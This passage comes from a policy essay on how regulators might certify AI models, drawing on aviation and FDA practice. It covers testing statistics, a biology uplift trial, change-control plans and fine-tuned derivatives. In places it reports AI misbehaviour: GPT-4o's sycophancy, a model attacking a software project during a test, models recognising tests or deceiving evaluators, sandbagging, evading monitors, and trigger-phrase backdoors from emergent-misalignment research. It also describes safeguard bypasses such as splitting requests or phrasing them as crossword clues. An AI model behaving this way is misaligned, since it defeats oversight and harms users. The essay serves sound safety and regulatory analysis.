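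The method works much less well for software, as NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software fails when an input triggers an error that was there from the beginning, rather than by wearing out. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 units at the same time would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

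Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. Engineers can fix errors as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement, but for one experimental program, finding the last error that had to be removed would still take about 340,000 years. They can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, they would rarely be wrong together. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which ran 27 versions on a million inputs, versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

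That experiment matters for AI because developers often rely on layers of safeguards. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, together they let through one in a million. But a request disguised as fiction might get past both, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples.

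Butler and Finelli describe one exception that helps AI developers. Testing can show very high reliability if a system rarely receives inputs in service but testers can feed them in quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing would fall to about 16 months. Developers can likewise run thousands of copies of a language model at once and collect millions of test conversations, but users can run thousands of copies too, which reduces this advantage.

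### What a clean run of tests can show

The number of conversations needed can be calculated by assuming that each one independently has the same probability *p* of a serious failure. The probability that *n* conversations in a row have no serious failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the testers see no failures at all, they can ask how large *p* could be without making that result surprising. By the usual 95 percent standard, the limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

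(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, zero failures in *n* independent trials supports a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The regulator tried 500 private requests on the fictional model Heron. If Heron had refused them all, the regulator could have concluded that Heron would help with fewer than about 0.6 percent of such requests, meeting the 99 percent standard.

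To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, the testers need three million conversations without a failure. If one conversation fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. A large developer could run either test.

But if users have a billion conversations a day, a rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a day. The tests can't rule out that many, though the true number could be zero. To support a claim of less than one failure a day, testers would need three billion conversations without a failure. For less than one a year, they would need more than a trillion.

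Whether a thousand failures a day is acceptable depends on what the failures are. Most people who received a dangerous answer would not want to use it, and many of the others would lack the skill. To estimate how many deaths the failures would cause, a regulator would need to know how many people would act on an answer and how many of them would succeed. The FAA can require a similar calculation for a commercial space launch, where the expected number of casualties must not exceed 0.0001, because engineers can work out where the debris would fall. Nobody has comparable data on people who might try to poison others. Salvador thinks certification might work without precise probabilities, for instance by requiring developers to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable once it is below a clearly unacceptable level.

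The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. If only one real conversation in a million is about pathogens, a random sample of three million will contain about three such conversations. Testers therefore write the dangerous requests themselves, and the result applies only to requests like theirs. If they produce three million requests by rewording 100 basic ones, the number of independent trials may be closer to 100 than to three million. They also need to mark the answers reliably, because an automatic marker that overlooks half of the failures doubles the number of trials required.

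Adversaries undermine the calculation most, because they don't choose requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in ten million defeats a model's safeguards. A test of three million random phrasings would then produce no failures about 74 percent of the time. But for attackers who found and shared the phrasing, the safeguards would fail close to 100 percent of the time, however low the average failure rate was.

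A statistical pass mark therefore suits accidents better than attacks. It could work well for a requirement that a coding agent must not delete files without permission, since hardly any users want that. For attacks, the regulator might do better to specify how hard a model must be to break. It could require, say, that ten skilled testers with full access to the product fail to find a reliable way past its safeguards within a month. That requirement would be specific, and a developer could show that its model met it, although another tester might still get past the safeguards.

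### Testing for help with biological weapons

The biology requirement calls for a trial with real people, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work through five tasks without being shown how. Together, the tasks imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

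The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

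The evidence is too weak to show that the models of mid-2025 meet a requirement not to double a novice's chances, though they appear to meet it easily. So few people finished that the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range that again reached 2.62. If the AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

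The trial therefore provides little evidence that the models are dangerous, but it would not satisfy an approval regulator either. By a rough calculation, ruling out a doubling would take several hundred people in each group, assuming the same low completion rate.

The trial may have overstated the help that a real product would give, because the models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block some of the answers. It may also have understated that help, because the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

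The trial's results were also out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026, as the trial had ended in August 2025. One of the newest models, Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only four days before the end. By December 2026, the models tested were several generations old. A regulator that required such a trial before each release would delay every model by months, and one that relied on old trials would approve new models on evidence about older ones.

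Written tests are much faster, but Hong and colleagues found a gap between test scores and what happens in a laboratory. Models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks before the trial began, yet novices gained only modestly from using the models. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A regulator could use written tests to decide which models need closer study, but if it used them as the pass mark, it might refuse models that give novices little practical help.

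Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it but still sells the model, so reaching this threshold isn't a failure. In a certification basis, a threshold like this could determine which safeguards a model must have. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. This threshold would be especially hard to test, since no ethics board would let volunteers try to invent a weapon and there are few past cases to learn from.

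### Models that recognise tests

To test the control requirement, evaluators usually put a model in a staged situation where misbehaving would help it achieve a goal, and watch what it does. An airplane climbs just as well whether or not an FAA pilot is on board, but a language model can sometimes detect from the text of the test that the situation is staged, and may then behave differently.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem in 2026, after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate therefore can't show whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting tests.

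*Certified Safe* raised a similar worry in 2024, citing experiments in which a chatbot model deceived its evaluators and warning that a model might behave well during training and destructively afterwards. Test results can also mislead without any secret plan, because a model may have learned from its training data to act cautiously in situations that resemble the test.

A model's ability to recognise tests also undermines the statistics. Three million clean trials support a low failure rate in situations the model takes for tests, but they may reveal little about situations it takes for real, and more trials of the same kind won't help. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use, and researchers can look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. Both approaches should improve the evidence, but a regulator would still have to decide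 how much undetected recognition to allow for.

The biology tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognised a test of dangerous knowledge could score below its ability. This is less of a worry in a trial like Hong and colleagues', where the model would have to mislead dozens of people for weeks while they checked its advice against real cells.

### What a safety case adds

For requirements that no single test can settle, Salvador suggests setting out the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers have used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The developer puts the main claim at the top of a diagram and splits it into smaller claims, explaining the reasoning behind each split, until every claim at the bottom has evidence to support it.

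For the biology requirement, the main claim might be that the model, as sold, gives novices little help with making a virus. To support it, the developer could claim that the model refuses most dangerous requests, that a filter catches most of the answers that get through, that staff notice and ban people who keep trying, and that thieves can't steal the weights and remove these protections. Test results would support the claims about the model and the filter, while records of past bans and a security audit would support the others. From this argument, the regulator can see that approval depends partly on the company's security, which no test of the model would reveal.

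The argument can fail if the developer leaves something out. Alder, the fictional developer from the previous section, never tried splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps. Even if every claim in its safety case were true and well supported, the model would still have been dangerous. A regulator's staff might notice the omission more easily in a diagram than in test reports, but only if they already knew that requests could be split this way.

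Small doubts about individual claims also add up. Some researchers propose giving each claim a probability and combining these to get a probability for the main claim. Suppose ten claims must all be true, and the regulator is 99 percent sure of each. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10 percent. When one safeguard backs up another, the pair can be much less likely to fail than either alone, but that calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently, as it does in aviation.

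A safety case for the control requirement would be simplest for a weak model. The developer could argue that the model isn't capable enough to evade its supervisors even if it tried, and cite the model's failures on difficult tasks as evidence, provided that it wasn't failing on purpose. As models improve, that argument stops working. The developer then has to claim either that its monitoring would catch any attempt or that the model has no tendency to try. Engineers can test monitoring by telling a model to evade it and seeing how often it succeeds. Evidence about the model's tendencies comes largely from staged situations, the tests that are least reliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Whoever judges the safety case should therefore give much more weight to one built on monitoring.

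### Pass marks in Europe and in the cockpit

The EU has partly avoided the problem by letting developers choose their own pass marks. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. For the most advanced models, a developer that signs the code defines risk tiers for each serious risk, including biological weapons and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do. The developer also explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

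This produces specific requirements without the government having to write them, and regulators can compare the results and learn from them. But two companies may set different limits, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to set lenient ones. The equivalent in aviation would be letting each manufacturer choose the climb gradient that its own airplane must achieve with one engine dead. The code isn't a certification basis yet, but it may be a sensible way to collect candidate requirements for a future one.

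Aviation regulators face a similar difficulty because manufacturers want to use machine learning in aircraft systems. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been drafting rules for this since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation given at an FAA meeting, describes the main obstacle. Conventional certification traces each piece of code to a requirement that a person wrote, but engineers can't do this for the weights of a trained model.

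The draft therefore covers only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change in service. Manufacturers can't use it for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The presenters described this as a cautious first step, with other kinds of machine learning to follow in a later edition. Despite the narrow scope, an early ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

European regulators are taking a similar approach. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely within a declared "operational domain", the range of conditions the applicant designed it for. It also suggests asking applicants what the system should *not* be used for. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, but according to Unmanned Airspace, it left generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension.

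For a system that helps pilots recognise runways, engineers can write down the operational domain, such as certain kinds of runway in certain light and weather, and check whether the training and test images cover it. A developer could do something similar for a narrow product, such as an assistant that only answers questions about train tickets. For a general-purpose model, the domain would be nearly everything that people write about. The aviation work therefore offers little help with certifying such a model as a whole, and it suggests that the people with the most experience of certification would not yet trust one with anything critical.

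Aviation regulators can set requirements for equipment even when nobody can define the situations it will face. The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment from its probability targets because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the chances. It instead requires particular design features or reliability tests, such as the rule about ten minutes of light. An AI regulator could treat loss of control the same way. It could require monitoring software that the model has no permission to alter, complete logs of what the model does, and a shutdown procedure that staff rehearse. Inspectors could check all of these without predicting how the model will behave. But they couldn't check whether the list of features is long enough, whereas the FAA had many real evacuations to learn from when it wrote its own list.

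## What exactly would be approved when models keep changing

A list of requirements is useful only if it applies to something definite. A certified airliner design stays the same until the certificate holder gets a change approved, but an AI service can keep the same name for a year while its developer changes almost every part of it.

### What can change under the same name

Each part of an AI service in the table can change without the service getting a new name, and each can affect its safety.

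| Part | What it does | A change that could undo a safety finding |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Retraining makes the model better at finding security holes |
| System prompt | Gives the model the developer's standing instructions | New wording makes the model readier to go along with a user's plans |
| Filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | A looser setting lets through advice on growing a pathogen |
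| Tools | Let the model search the web, run programs or operate other software | A model that could only describe a cyberattack can now carry one out |
| Memory | Keeps notes from a user's earlier conversations | A user spreads a dangerous request over several days |
| Computing effort | Sets how much work the model does on each answer | With more effort, the model solves a problem it failed in the tests |
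| User access | Sets who may use the service | The developer opens a product for vetted security companies to everyone |

Findings about what a model can do depend mainly on its weights, its tools and how much computation it uses. *Certified Safe* gives a simple example of improving performance without changing the weights, in which software asks the model the same question many times and submits only the best answer. Findings about what users can get from the service also depend on the system prompt, filters, memory and access. Many changes, such as a friendlier greeting in the system prompt, affect neither kind of finding, but it can be hard to tell in advance which changes are harmless.

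### Three possible baselines

The weights alone would be the easiest thing to approve. A regulator can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file, and any alteration to the weights will change the fingerprint. But the developer could then switch off the filters or connect the model to new tools without new approval. It would also need approval for any retraining, even if that only improved the model's spelling.

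Approving the weights together with the safeguards would fit the evidence better, since a safety case usually relies on both. The approval would still not cover new tools, longer memory or greater computing effort. It would also freeze the filters, the part developers most need to change quickly when attackers get past them.

A certificate for the whole service would cover everything in the table, but often there is no single service to approve. OpenAI tries out new versions on a small share of users, so two people may be talking to different models under the same name. Memory also makes the service slightly different for each user. Even a certificate this broad would not cover what customers build when they connect the model to their own software, and the web pages a model reads can change without the developer doing anything.

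The most workable baseline for approval is probably the model's weights and safeguards, with limits on everything else. A type certificate already combines a design with operating limitations, and the deployment card in *Certified Safe* could do the same by listing the permitted tools, the maximum computing effort and the kinds of customer. The developer could change these freely within the limits. The regulator would have to test the model at those limits, with every permitted tool switched on, because milder tests could understate what it can do. The regulator would also need a rule for changes to the weights and safeguards, which would be hard to write, as an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows.

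### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the new version combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being sycophantic, or too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

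The update had generally scored well in OpenAI's tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

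OpenAI had completed the release by Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

A rule requiring approval for every change to the weights would have applied to this update, but the update might well have passed. A regulator's requirements could easily have omitted sycophancy, as OpenAI's own tests did. Anthropic's proposed framework, for example, covers only four kinds of catastrophic risk. If developers could classify their own changes as minor, as some European aircraft companies can, the regulator might never have seen the update. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

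The testers' doubts offered the best chance of stopping the release. An official who had to be shown all the test notes and could refuse a model for an unlisted danger might have asked for more evidence. That official would also have had less reason than OpenAI to be impressed by the update's popularity. But a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is a weak legal basis for refusing it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over such concerns, even when it cannot measure them precisely.

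Whether a re-approval rule would have slowed the repair depends on how the rule treated each step. The regulator would already have approved the previous version, so the rule could let OpenAI return to it at any time. But nobody outside the company had examined the new system prompt, so under any baseline that included the system prompt, OpenAI would have needed permission to change it late on a Sunday night.

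Ordinary product reviews take far longer than OpenAI took to withdraw the update. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 162 days between application and decision for devices authorised in 2024. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and reviewing them one after another at that pace would have taken more than two years.

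### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan should contain, and the FDA's current guidance, from August 2025, keeps them.

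The manufacturer first describes the changes, which should be few, specific and testable. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is hospital software that monitors signals such as heart activity and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The description also covers how often the software will change, whether updates will be automatic or involve a person, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

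The modification protocol then sets out where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the software and inform users, and what results the retrained software must achieve. The test data must be separate from the training data. The retrained alarm software must produce significantly fewer false alarms than the original and keep its detection rate within a fixed margin of the original's. If a change fails these tests and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

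The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the last version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each update were allowed to detect half a percentage point fewer emergencies than the one before, the detection rate could fall five points over ten updates even though every update passed its test.

The last part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination. A similar assessment might have helped OpenAI, whose separate improvements to GPT-4o did harm only when combined.

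A significant change that the plan does not describe generally needs a new application. If the retrained alarm software turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable, the manufacturer cannot sell it for that purpose without one, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. Even a change the plan describes is not covered if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different standard to decide which answers are correct. Selling a device after breaking the plan can be illegal, and changing the plan generally requires another review.

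At least one manufacturer has used a plan to update diagnostic software. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a new version of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version did no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

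Few manufacturers have predetermined change control plans, though the counts disagree. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. Almarie and colleagues found 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted another 22 in radiology in 2025, which would bring the total to 50, more than the 43 Dabek and colleagues found over all three years. The FDA's records may partly explain the disagreement, since its database and its summaries of individual devices conflicted in 9 of the 34 radiology cases in that review. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues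 could not identify why so few manufacturers use the plans.

Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system will require a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the initial assessment. But according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how detailed that description must be.

These plans are harder to apply to a general-purpose model because they depend on the product having a defined purpose. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international group of medical regulators agreed in August 2026 that planned changes must stay within the software's original intended use. That is a strict limit for software that examines skin lesions, but it excludes very little for a model that people use for almost everything. An AI plan would instead need to set limits on abilities,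 tools and users. It would also have to require a review if the model gained an unexpected ability, even one the developer never advertised, since users may discover it themselves.

### A sample plan for an AI model

Suppose that Alder, the fictional developer whose testers never tried splitting a dangerous request into steps, has since fixed that weakness and won approval for a public assistant. The approval covers the weights and safeguards, and Alder's plan for changing one of the filters might look like this:

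- **Planned change:** Alder may retrain the filter against biological weapons once a week, using newly discovered attacks. The model's weights, tools and memory stay the same.
- **Protocol:** Alder tests each new filter on 10,000 dangerous requests, and the regulator runs another 10,000 that it keeps private. On each set, the new filter may block at most half a percentage point fewer requests than the original did. It must also wrongly block no more than 1 percent of ordinary biology questions.
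- **Impact assessment:** The filter might learn to recognise new attacks but forget old ones, or it might start refusing to help students and doctors. The tests measure both risks.
- **Withdrawal:** Alder keeps the previous filter ready and restores it if the new one performs worse in use.

A few weeks later, users discover that the filter misses requests written as crossword clues. Alder retrains the filter on examples of them, and the new version passes all the tests. The plan covers this change, so Alder can release it without applying again.

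Alder then wants the assistant to remember earlier conversations. A user could then ask for one harmless-looking step of a harmful task each day, and a filter that checks each conversation separately might not detect the pattern. The plan doesn't allow changes to memory and contains no tests for it, so Alder must submit a new application.

The sample plan is easy to write because a filter does one task, much like medical software. A plan for retraining the whole model would have to include tests of every ability covered by the original approval. Much of this testing could be automated and done overnight, but an eight-week laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' could not be run for every update. The plan could require the automated tests each time and a fuller review whenever a dangerous ability improved by more than a set amount.

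### Urgent fixes

A plan covers foreseen changes, but a developer may urgently need to fix something that nobody foresaw. Under the rule in *Certified Safe*, the developer only has to notify the regulator first. This is fast, but it treats a small correction and a risky one much alike.

A better rule might let a developer immediately make any change that only restricts the service, such as suspending a tool, tightening a filter or limiting access, as long as it told the regulator the same day. The developer could also go back to an approved version, unless that version had a serious flaw that the update fixed. Restrictions can also do harm, for example if a stricter filter stops a nurse from getting advice about an overdose, but the developer can usually reverse them quickly.

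A new system prompt is harder to classify. An instruction to flatter users less might change the model's answers on other subjects in unexpected ways, even though it looks like a restriction. Retraining the weights could have even wider effects. In both cases, the regulator could let the developer release the fix temporarily after running the automated tests. The developer would then have to withdraw it after, say, 14 days unless the regulator had confirmed it.

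Developers would have an incentive to call ordinary improvements urgent. To discourage this, the regulator could require them to identify the weakness each urgent update fixes and keep unrelated changes out of the same release. That would also make it easier to find the cause if the fix went wrong. When an update to GPT-4o went wrong, OpenAI had to work out how several changes had interacted.

In its guidance, the FDA asks whether manufacturers will have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. An AI regulator could require developers to have such a plan and rehearse it. Restoring the old GPT-4o took about a day, so developers would also need faster temporary measures, such as OpenAI's change to the system prompt.

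### Models that learn while in use

Some AI services already adapt to their users through memory, which leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI found cases where memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. An evaluator with a new account would miss such cases, so certification tests should include accounts with long histories. Developers also retrain models on user feedback, but they release the result as a new version, which a regulator can treat like any other update.

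A model whose weights change during use is much harder to approve, because it may no longer be the model the evaluators tested. The FDA is willing to consider plans for medical devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the automatic updates can go. In practice, manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, an article on governing medical AI that adapts.

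Locking a model can also make it less safe, since its accuracy may decline as patients and medical practice change. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers in Europe to sell static models anyway. They support the European Commission's proposal to allow change control plans for medical devices, but think such plans cannot accommodate open-ended learning.

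For a language model, the obstacle is the amount of testing required. If the weights changed after every conversation, a test that took millions of conversations would be out of date almost immediately. The developer could instead save up what the model would have learned, apply it to a copy once a week, and release the copy only after testing it. A change control plan could cover that routine, though users would have to wait for the improvements.

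This solution fails if every user has a separate model that learns from that user alone. Evaluators could not test millions of different models before each update. They could test a sample and limit how far each copy's weights may move from those of the approved model, but a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

Gradual changes are also easy to miss after release. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of harmful incidents cannot capture a slow decline in performance because that is not a reportable event. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or specified how much decline would trigger retraining. An AI regulator could require developers to run the same tests on the live service every day and report any drift beyond a set amount, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

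## Fine-tuned and derivative models under a changed-product rule

A developer that updates its own service knows what it changed, has the earlier test results and can usually undo the update. Other people who alter a model or build on it may have none of these advantages. A customer can fine-tune it, a hobbyist can shrink it to run on a laptop, and a rival can train a different model on its answers. A regulator would have to decide how much of the original approval still applies to each resulting model, and who has to prove compliance where it no longer does.

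Aviation regulators use the changed-product rule to deal with a similar problem, because manufacturers often amend an approved design instead of starting again.

### How aviation treats an altered design

The FAA tightened the rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a major change and every area it affects must normally meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies to make the change. The manufacturer may use older requirements, though none older than those in the existing certificate, if:

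- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
- the requirement concerns an area that the change does not affect; or
- meeting the newer requirement would add little safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if the airplane does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it are no longer valid. Whether the manufacturer renames the airplane does not matter. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) lists examples. On a small airplane, replacing a conventional tail with a T-shaped one changes the configuration, and building the main structure from composites instead of metal changes the principles of construction. Pressurising a previously unpressurised cabin invalidates certification assumptions.

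The FAA considers the cumulative effect of small changes. If a manufacturer wants to increase an airplane's weight by 5 percent, after earlier increases of 4 and 3 percent that did not bring newer requirements, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent. A change can also affect parts of the airplane that were not modified. An extra fuel tank may alter how fuel moves through the whole system, so the manufacturer may have to show again that the old tanks comply.

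The exceptions also have limits. An applicant can argue that a new requirement would cost far more than its safety benefit justifies, but cannot cite its own small size or lack of money. Even when a change is not significant, the FAA will apply newer requirements if the old ones are inadequate. For instance, a manufacturer that adds an electronic display of critical flight data to an older airliner must protect the display against lightning, even if the airliner's original requirements did not include lightning protection.

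The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a manufacturer to get a new type certificate when a change, such as a different number of engines on a small airplane, leaves too little of the old evidence usable.

An outsider who wants to make a lesser but still major change needs a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the original type certificate and the FAA's approval of the change, according to the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*. The modifier must show that the altered airplane meets the requirements, but does not have to certify the rest of it from scratch. The tests for whether a change is significant are the same whether the manufacturer or an outsider proposes it.

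### Applying the tests to AI

Most of these tests have a plausible AI equivalent.

| Aviation test | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Minor change: no appreciable effect on airworthiness | A new greeting, or a correction to a help page the model consults |
| General configuration not retained | A chat assistant becomes an agent that operates other software |
| Principles of construction not retained | A new architecture, or a very different method of training |
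| Certification assumptions no longer valid | The model runs without a filter on which its safety case relied |
| Area not affected by the change | The security of the data centre, when only the system prompt changes |
| Newer requirement adds little safety or is impractical | A new test that largely repeats one the model has passed |
| Change so extensive that it needs a new certificate | A model from a new pretraining run |

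The test about assumptions is the most useful for AI and the hardest to define. Congress ordered a review of the changed-product rule in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an amended version of a 1960s design. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the agency aimed to finish its update by the end of 2025, but an advisory committee was still sending the FAA recommendations in July 2026. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) concluded that people had difficulty applying the existing definition of certification assumptions consistently. Some thought officials were using it as a "wild card" to call changes significant.

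The committee proposed defining the assumptions as the conditions, behaviours and uses under which the manufacturer showed that the product complied. They stop being valid when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the manufacturer needs a new way to show compliance, such as new test methods. Flying without a pilot would be such a change, and reducing the minimum crew might be.

Suppose a regulator approved a coding assistant on the assumption that a programmer would read each command before it ran. Letting the assistant run commands unattended would invalidate that assumption, much as reducing an aircraft's crew might invalidate the assumptions behind its certification. The old tests would have measured whether the assistant suggested bad commands. The developer would now need to test what it does when it works unattended for several hours.

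Other assumptions can fail without any visible change to the product. For example, if an update makes a model better at recognising when it is being tested, the model may still pass the old tests, but the results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

The exceptions that let a changed aircraft meet older requirements matter less for AI, because a new AI requirement may only mean running another test, while a new aviation standard may mean redesigning a wing. A regulator could therefore apply its latest tests to every major change and consider exceptions only when a model would need expensive retraining to pass.

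### What a small fine-tune can change

The exception for unaffected areas works because engineers can trace how one part of an airplane affects another. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. These results suggest that a regulator cannot assume fine-tuning leaves any part of a model's behaviour unaffected.

Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw but did not mention it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI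 should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. On a wider set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

The researchers also trained comparison models. One learned from the same requests paired with secure code. Another learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second model's insecure code was the same as in the original experiment, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have made the difference. A regulator that classified fine-tunes by reading a summary of their training data could easily miss this distinction.

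Ordinary safety tests might miss the problem too. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model that researchers had deliberately trained to comply with them. Another version learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and it rarely gave misaligned answers without that phrase. An evaluator who did not know the phrase would probably have passed this version.

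The percentages depend heavily on the model and the questions, and newer models may react differently. But training data other than insecure code can cause the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, in some cases getting misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. It appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. OpenAI researchers found that a small fine-tune on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the damage.

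Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the person doing it intending to, though most fine-tunes have no such effect and many make a model safer or more accurate. For a change to the weights, the affected area should therefore be the whole model until tests show otherwise. The tests should include subjects unrelated to the fine-tune.

### The EU's one-third guideline

European regulators have chosen a much simpler test. The AI Act does not specify when a modified model becomes a new one, or who is then responsible for it, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission filled the gap in July 2025 with guidelines on general-purpose models. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes its "provider", with legal duties of their own, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities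 or systemic risk. The Commission assumes the change is significant when the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

For a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is

6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A customer might fine-tune that model with 10²¹ FLOP. As a share of the original training, this is

10²¹ ÷ (6 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.000017, or about 0.002 percent.

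The customer would have to use 20,000 times as much computation to reach the line.

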